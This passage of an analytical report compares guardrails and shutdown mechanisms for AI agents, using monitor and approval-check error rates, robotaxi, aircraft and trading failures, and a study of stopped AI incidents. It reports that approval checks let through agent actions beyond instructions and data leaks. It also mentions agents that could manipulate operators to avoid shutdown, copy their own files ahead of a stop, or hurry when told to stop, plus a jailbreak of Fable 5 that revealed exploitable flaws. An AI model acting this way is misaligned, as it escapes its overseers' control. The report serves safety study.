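The chance within five steps was 46%, but it depended heavily on the task. It was 85% in research and communication tasks and below 5% from any level in system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses separate figures for each type of task and intervenes when the forecast passes a threshold. It can block the action, warn the agent, suggest a safer action or wait for a person's approval.

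On 72 runs it had not seen before, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened. It raised a false alarm in 4 of the 34 harmless runs (11.8%), though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 5% to 27%. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the harmless runs. Showing that model the last three actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

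The comparison overstates the monitor's ability, because the type of task nearly determined the outcome. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every research, communication and data-handling run, and no others, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms in 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). The monitor did no better than this rule, so it may have succeeded mostly by identifying the type of task.

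The definition of a violation is also rough. The labels record that an agent read sensitive data and then sent something out, but not what it sent, so an agent that had removed the customers' details could still count as a violator. The tasks ran in a simulated environment, and the researchers tested the monitor on finished recordings, so the test doesn't show whether a warned agent would have completed its task safely. If every communication task does end in a leak, removing the external email tool would prevent leaks more reliably than predicting them.

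Early warning is also difficult because a monitor that has to act in time cannot wait for the outcome, which is often the best clue. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors that checked a model's reasoning missed 38.3% of errors when they saw all of it and 42.2% when they judged it step by step.

A monitor's threshold should also depend on what its alarm triggers. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that learns patterns in a coding agent's steps and predicts when a task will fail. At a strict setting, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. However, around 84% of the runs in the dataset failed, so flagging every run would have been correct almost as often. The paper recommends the strict setting for resetting an agent automatically and the looser one for alerting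 a person.

### Miss and false-alarm rates for automated approval

Several companies now let a program approve their coding agents' actions in place of the user. The table gives published error rates for Anthropic's check and, in the last row, for a set of general monitoring rules.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from real use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
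| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | No figure |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | No figure |
| Anthropic, attacks designed by Apollo Research | 7% | No figure |
| Anthropic's check in an outside test | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| General monitoring rules | About 30% of attacks | 29.3% of harmless runs |

The figure for leaks comes from the blog gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's March 2026 results. For the fourth row, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the check. Anthropic then gave the check more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those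 the earlier version had caught.

The check did much worse in the outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the test used 128 scenarios, which varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. The agent often went further than its instructions allowed, and the check let through 115 of 142 such actions (81%). This doesn't contradict the 17%, which comes from a different set of actions, but a company whose staff give loose instructions should not count on the lower figure.

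The last row comes from research cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). Those rules caught about 70% of two kinds of attack but also fired in almost 30% of harmless runs. That many false alarms would make them hard to use as a guardrail and useless as a trigger for shutdown.

General-purpose filters can perform even worse. Chen and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, the records of 400 agent runs, 80 of which included a risky action. It flagged six runs, only one of which included a risky action. An instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour worked slightly better, cutting the rate of risky runs from 20% to 17%. It prevented some risky actions but led to new ones in runs that had been safe.

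Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous (an invented figure) and that, at Anthropic's rates, the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the check blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one block in six is justified. If each block shut the agent down, preventing 83 dangerous actions would also cause about 400 needless shutdowns.

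OpenAI has published approval rates for a similar check in its coding agent, Codex. In the company's own use, the check approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the agent's sandbox. Including actions inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. These figures show that the check rarely blocks actions, but they don't measure its accuracy, because a check that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI tested safety partly on invented cases because dangerous actions are rare in its own use.

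Differences in published attack success rates between products can reflect their models as well as their guardrails. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which the agent read material containing hostile instructions. With automated checks on, no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's check. With the checks off, the rates were 0.09% for Anthropic's models and 19.03% for OpenAI's. Most of the difference between the products therefore came from the models, and OpenAI's check stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of its check.

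The checks also differ in the information they use. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Codex's check reads part of what the agent's tools return and can look things up, while the other two read only the user's messages and the agent's requests. The study found that such checks work better when they include an explicit statement of what the agent is authorised to do. An outside check may therefore fail because it lacks this statement, a problem that a better classifier would not fix.

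### What human supervisors catch

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. Their overall rate was 13.6%, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check missed were therefore also unusually hard for people to spot.

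Outside the experiment, many users skip approvals altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding agent began with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Asking someone to approve a plan might therefore use their attention better than asking about each step. The rejection rates don't prove this, because a user may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste and approve a dangerous one.

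Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This was not a controlled experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

These studies measure whether a person refuses a request while the agent waits for an answer. A supervisor with a stop button instead has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and decide to act while the agent keeps working. In the invoice example, a ten-minute delay raised the number of fraudulent payments from three to eight. None of these experiments timed how long a supervisor takes to stop a working agent.

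### Comparisons that are still missing

No published experiment appears to have compared guardrails with shutdown mechanisms by testing the same agent on the same dangerous tasks. Studies of guardrails mostly report miss and false-alarm rates for single actions, while studies of shutdown mechanisms mostly report how often a model obeys an instruction to stop. Neither measures how much harm the control prevented or how much useful work it prevented, so these results cannot show which control is better for a given task.

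A direct comparison of guardrails and stop mechanisms would need four groups: one with neither, one with a guardrail, one with a stop mechanism, and one with both. The group with both would also show whether the two tend to fail together. This must be known to calculate their combined protection, and Yang has measured it only between guardrails. Tests of the stop mechanism would have to include the person who triggers it, so that the results reflect any delay.

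Nobody seems to have tested how guardrails and shutdown mechanisms affect each other. An agent that a guardrail has repeatedly blocked might be more likely to resist being stopped, or more likely to comply. People who can stop an agent at any moment may also supervise its individual actions less carefully.

The hardest gap to close is in testing what an agent does before anyone orders a stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would count as fully obedient in their tests even if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. Testing for such manipulation would mean giving agents some influence over whether the order is sent, and running the test long enough for them to use it.

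## Guardrails and stops in vehicles, aircraft and financial markets

Robotaxis, aircraft and stock exchanges have used both guardrails and stops for years, though nobody has yet compared the two by testing them on the same AI agent. Accidents in these fields show the harm that results when each control fails, and sometimes when it works as designed.

### A robotaxi that moved again after stopping

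On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the collision from two partly redacted reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she paused in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human driver hit her there, and she ended up in front of the robotaxi. Times in the table are in seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

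| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other driver hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the robotaxi speeds up slightly. |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software orders the car to brake and steer. |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and then runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop. |
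| 1.83 s | It starts moving again with her underneath. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

The emergency braking was a guardrail, but it acted too late. The software had lost track of the pedestrian and braked only because something was in the road ahead. The stop that followed lasted a twentieth of a second.

The car moved off again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it began pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped position. Koopman points out that reaching this condition does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. Because a person was under the car, it would have been safest for it to stay where it had already stopped.

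One of the car's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them. A much cruder check for wheel slip ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made a front wheel spin, and the software treated this as a fault and slowed the car to a halt. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something should wait for a person before it moves. The wait would have been short in Cruise's case, because its remote staff had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact. The car was already pulling over by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars quick to move because stalled robotaxis had blocked traffic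 and drawn heavy criticism.

Cruise kept its fleet on the road after the collision, and its chief executive called the event an extremely rare "edge case". California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, which stopped the driverless service. Cruise then recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its staff. Koopman thinks the collision alone need not have closed the service, and that Cruise's failure to tell regulators promptly about the dragging mattered more.

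### When every car asks for help at once

Waiting for a person is a good fallback only if somebody answers quickly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

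The cars belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo does not say in that account how many cars stalled.

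A small shortage of staff is enough to cause long waits. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another 15 minutes.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to release them in a particular order. That is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

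As the power cut continued, Waymo paused the whole service. It instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo lost the evening's business, but the pause cleared the streets, which the cars' individual stops had not done. Waymo later began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when the service was small, but with a larger fleet the delays had become hazardous.

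On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan lost their connection to the company's cloud platform and halted on main roads, including the city's ring roads, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng. Their "minimal risk" strategy was to stop where they were. Several drivers ran into the back of stationary cars. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, where neither the SOS button nor the phone in the car brought effective help, until traffic police got them out. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number of cars at 100 or more and records a police statement that nobody had reported injuries.

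The table compares the three cases.

| Case | What the system treated as safe | Why it was unsafe | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco | Stopping after pulling over | A pedestrian was under the car. | California suspended the service, and Cruise recalled its cars. |
| Waymo, San Francisco | Waiting for confirmation | Waiting cars added to the jams. | Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts. |
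| Baidu, Wuhan | Stopping in the lane after losing the connection | Other drivers hit the cars, and passengers could not leave. | Baidu suspended the service for more than three months. |

Baidu's cars stopped by default when a signal was missing, as AI chips would under the proposed "keep-alive" scheme. This default keeps a car from driving when nobody can supervise it, but it also lets one broken connection halt a whole fleet. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car that loses its connection or remote help to respond reasonably using its own systems. The car might, for example, drive to the next exit and park. This fallback would work without the lost connection or help, but it would rely more on the car's own judgement, which failed in the Cruise collision.

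### Automatic safety functions in aircraft

The F-16's automatic pull-up, described earlier, has a much better record. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since it entered service in 2014. Its designers gave it a narrow job that requires data on the terrain and the aircraft's flight path, but not on what the pilot is trying to do.

MCAS, an automatic function meant to help prevent accidents, caused two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. It pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could push again after the pilots had corrected it. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in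 March 2019, killing 157.

The pilots could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor it used to move part of the tail. A different crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and had landed safely. The crew on the fatal flight did not use them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had to work out what was wrong while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

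The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, which stopped MCAS. The fallback was to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn it far enough. They then appear to have switched the motor back on to move the tail, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A working stop can therefore be inadequate if the fallback does not work under the conditions that made people stop the system.

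Regulators grounded the fleet within days of the second crash, more than four months after the first. Airlines had to park nearly 400 aircraft, and the US grounding lasted twenty months. Boeing added limits to MCAS, which was itself a guardrail. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

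Aviation also has a stop, the go-around, that pilots rarely use even when the rules require it. If an airliner is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height before landing, the approach counts as unstable, and the crew must break off the landing and climb away. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Airline pilots have the authority and training to go around, and a written trigger tells them when to do it, so the low figure needs another explanation. The most likely one is that most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so crews come to see the rule as too cautious. A go-around also uses fuel, takes time and carries some risk. Crews are not necessarily wrong to continue in the other 97% of cases, but the 3% figure shows that a written trigger is weak protection if the people who must act on it regularly see it prove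 unnecessary.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a program sent unintended trading orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, traces the loss to old code in a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges.

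In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg, a part of the router's code, but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the function Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, it installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician mistakenly left one of the eight servers without the new code, and no one else checked the work.

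When the market opened on 1 August, that server began filling orders without counting them as complete. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and over 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had several limits and warnings that failed to stop the router:

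- An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block any orders.
- The main monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

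The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average increase of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a program that enforced the unused $2 million limit would have blocked further orders within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the router when it malfunctioned. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight would have lost some legitimate business if it had disconnected the router first, but it lost an average of about $10 million a minute by leaving it connected.

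Knight did use automatic shutdowns elsewhere, to stop certain strategies in one of its trading groups when their losses passed a limit. The SEC criticised the firm for responding to earlier errors too narrowly. After test data caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million in 2011, Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### A limit on each order and a switch for all of them

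The United States had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have guardrails that reject any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they appear to be duplicates.

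Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. It paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013) and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given every broker a strong reason to check its limits.

Limits can still become useless after a firm has installed them. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists several such faults in *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels for their business. Some failed to make sure that limits they had raised temporarily during the day went back down. Others ran several separate controls without considering what those controls allowed in total. A company with ten AI agents could make the same mistake if it gave each agent its own spending limit without considering how much they could spend together.

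European rules also require trading firms to have a stop. Under the EU regulation's article on *Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately at every trading venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one faulty algorithm without cancelling other orders.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single switch, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all or any part of its orders. ESMA also wants the procedures to be gradual enough to limit disorder in the market, since withdrawing every order at once can itself cause disorder.

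FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to provide a second stop by cancelling a firm's orders on request if the firm is technically unable to do so itself, or if the order book contains mistaken duplicates. This stop works even if the firm's own systems have failed, because it runs on the venue's equipment.

A kill function would have limited Knight's losses, but only from the moment somebody used it. It cancels waiting orders, but Knight's router had its orders filled within moments, and those trades would have stood. Knight would also have had to disconnect the faulty router to stop it from sending more orders.

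### Halting a whole market

A circuit breaker stops trading for everybody when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The breakers tripped only once, in 1997, before the pandemic triggered them four times in March 2020. The table uses figures from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which a group of exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request.

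| Date in March 2020 | Trading halted at | Index at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index ended lower than when the halt began. A halt should give people time to think but cannot undo bad news, so these falls do not by themselves show that the halts failed. The Working Group found that prices became calmer soon after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had worked as intended without causing harm. However, its members ran or used the system they were judging, and they could not observe the same days without a halt.

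The halts also did not stop trading in related markets immediately. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index had to stop trading manually after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the four halts. The Chicago exchange later matched its overnight price limits to the 7% threshold, and it now reopens five minutes before the stock market to give investors some prices to refer to. The Working Group also recommended an independent calculation of the index, because a single wrong value could halt the entire market needlessly or prevent a necessary halt.

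China's experience was much worse. From the start of January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that the first halt on 4 January began at 1:12 pm. Trading then resumed for about six minutes before the index's move reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, the article reports, the first halt came at about 9:42 am, and the market had closed for the day by about 10:00, half an hour after it opened.

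The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that the regulator's spokesman denied the breaker was the main cause of the slump, but said that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect". BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports the regulator's view that the breaker had amplified the swings. Analysts blamed thresholds that were too low and too close together. The threshold for ending the day's trading was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for the first halt, compared with thirteen in the United States.

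### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

As prices fall toward the threshold for a trading halt, investors who may need to sell later in the day have a reason to sell before trading stops. Their selling pushes prices down and brings the halt closer, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market with and without a circuit breaker and found that the breaker made prices more volatile as they neared the threshold.

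The researchers then looked for the same pattern in S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. These records cannot fully separate the breaker's effect from that of the news, because very bad news has usually just come out when the market is nearly 7% down.

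WFE, the exchanges' trade body, reached the opposite conclusion about March 2020. Its researchers found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The studies measured different things, since WFE's looked closely at four halts and the other followed the approach to a threshold over several years. WFE's members operate circuit breakers, so its favourable result warrants some caution.

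The evidence from elsewhere is mixed too. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the 2016 halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks as they approached their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. An expected halt probably changes how people trade, but the effect seems to depend heavily on where the thresholds are.

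Hui Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should reflect how much a market normally moves, so a volatile market like China's needs wider ones. He would also look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly before halting it. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 and thought the US market would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, all four halts that month were false trips by his standard, even though the exchanges consider them a success.

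### What carries over to general-purpose AI agents

Knight's $2 million limit is the most useful warning for companies that run AI agents. A limit shown on a screen works only if somebody is watching it, unless the program also enforces it automatically. Comparing outputs with inputs would also suit many agents. If the invoice agent has received 40 invoices today and sent 60 payments, the program should stop paying, whatever the explanation.

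Companies can also copy Europe's rule on identifying who is behind each trading order. In June 2026, the US government required the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An operator that records which agent made each request, and on whose behalf, can stop one agent and leave the others running.

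Operators need to decide in advance when to use a stop, and the Knight case shows why a company should disconnect a faulty agent before trying to repair it. Practice also helps. US market data providers test the circuit breakers four times a year, and in March 2020 stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, which the Working Group attributes partly to experience with the first three. A company could rehearse shutting down its agents, including having people take over their work.

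A backlog like Waymo's could occur wherever many agents refer decisions to the same few people. If a supplier changed its bank, hundreds of payments might need approval on the same morning. The company would have to decide in advance whether unanswered requests should wait or some could go ahead under a lower limit.

Something like the magnet effect may occur in agents. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, one model hurried to finish its work when it was ordered to stop and told that its computing budget was nearly used up. Nobody has shown that agents generally speed up as a limit approaches, but a company can reduce the risk by making an agent's last permitted actions no more harmful than its first. A spending cap does not ensure this if the agent can also delete files.

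Other lessons transfer poorly to AI agents. An exchange can halt all trading in a stock at once because every order on the exchange passes through it, but an AI agent seldom has a single point where someone can halt everything it does. Exchanges can also cancel some trades that get past their safeguards, as the options markets did, whereas a company usually cannot recall an email or a leaked file.

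Engineers can also measure danger in cars, aircraft and markets, for example by the distance to the ground or the fall in an index. An agent can do serious harm without changing any such measurement, for example by sending one confidential document to the wrong person. The F-16's guardrail works so well partly because hitting the ground is always bad, whereas few of the actions a general-purpose agent takes are bad in every situation.

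None of the machines in these cases tried to defeat its controls. Investors come closest when they trade ahead of a halt they expect, but the exchange can see their orders. An AI agent could act ahead of a stop through steps that look like ordinary work, such as making an extra copy of its files.

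## How AI systems that caused harm were stopped, or were not

An AI system that causes harm usually keeps running. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, and found no stop of any kind in 972 (80%).

Perez started with the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026, the oldest from 2003, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. He then used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the other 1,400 from their reports, with neither model shown the other's answers. The questions were whether the AI system was central to the harm, what had stopped it, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental.

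Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. The rule is difficult to apply evenly. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Perez counts that as a stop, although the harm was also complete.

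### What stopped the other 241

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a company, such as withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a regulator or another part of government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. California suspended the robotaxi company Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

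Built-in cut-offs come last in the table, but this does not show that they work less well than institutions. A cut-off that acts before anyone is hurt leaves little to report. Crash reports, for example, do not count the crashes that the F-16's automatic pull-up prevented. Guardrails also leave little to report, since nobody files an incident report when a spending limit refuses a payment. The database accepts near harms but does not label them, so their number is unknown. Perez's study therefore measures what happened after other safeguards had failed or where none existed, and cannot show how much harm guardrails prevent.

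### Missing authority, missing technology and unused stops

Perez also examined what was missing in the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system by pressing a switch or using a legal power, but did not. In the other 632, nobody had set up a way to stop it. In 506 of these, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or require its use. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology. Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible in principle.

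His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but the courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and there was no other institution to suspend it. An example of missing technology is a Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016, killing its driver. Its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky, and the hazard detection that could have stopped the car did not yet exist.

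The pattern is different for agents, which in this study include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The table divides all 1,213 incidents by how independently the system acted. Perez reports some of these figures as percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
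| Not an agent | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Of the 82 agents in the table that nobody stopped, 35 had no stop in place, and in 30 of those cases the technology was missing. Perez therefore wants the law to require a technical capacity to stop such systems. But the other 47 agents already had a stop that someone could have used, a problem he emphasises less. Building more stops would not have helped in those cases unless it also made people quicker to use them. Airline crews have the same problem when they continue an unstable approach instead of aborting the landing.

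The study contains little evidence about agents that work only in software. Of the 30 agents for which technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. Agents were stopped more often than other systems, but the evidence does not show whether this was because people are warier of them or because the danger is more obvious.

Perez classifies only two of the 1,213 incidents as cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case is clear evidence of an agent planning to avoid shutdown, the behaviour that worries Thornley and others.

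### How reliable the counts are

The two models agreed on whether the AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what had stopped it in 80%, and on whether a stop had been possible in 60%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because most incidents fall into one category. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to understate agreement when one category is so common.

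Perez settled some disagreements between the models himself and used rules he had set beforehand for the rest. He also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five. So two models from different companies can make the same mistake, as Yang found with AI judges.

The finding that most systems were not stopped holds despite these doubts. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% involved no stop. Deciding the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall figure from 80% to about 86%. However, the data cover only harms that somebody noticed and reported, mostly recent and highly visible ones such as deepfakes, so they can't reliably show how often people stop AI systems in general.

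The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less secure. Perez has a rule that counts harms from deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as cases of missing authority, because he thinks the main thing missing is a legal duty to remove the content. But he also notes that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which would be a reason to call the gap technical.

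Perez tested the effect of this rule on the 78 cases where it had settled a disagreement between the models. Counting those as technical would lower the share of missing authority from 80% to 68%. But the models also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, authority would be missing in 257 cases and technology in 375, which would reverse the result. The 80% figure therefore depends partly on how the categories are defined. The result for agents does not have this weakness, because technology was the more common explanation even though the rule favours the legal one. But that result rests on only 35 cases and on judgements about autonomy, which were among the least reliable in the study.

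### A government order withdraws two models

Three cases became known in the summer of 2026, after Perez took his snapshot of the database. They show in more detail who notices a problem, who acts and how a system returns to service.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had guardrails, including classifiers that blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and went only to a small number of organisations that use it to find and repair security flaws.

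According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's guardrails and got the model to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to both models.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and also covered the company's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models running.

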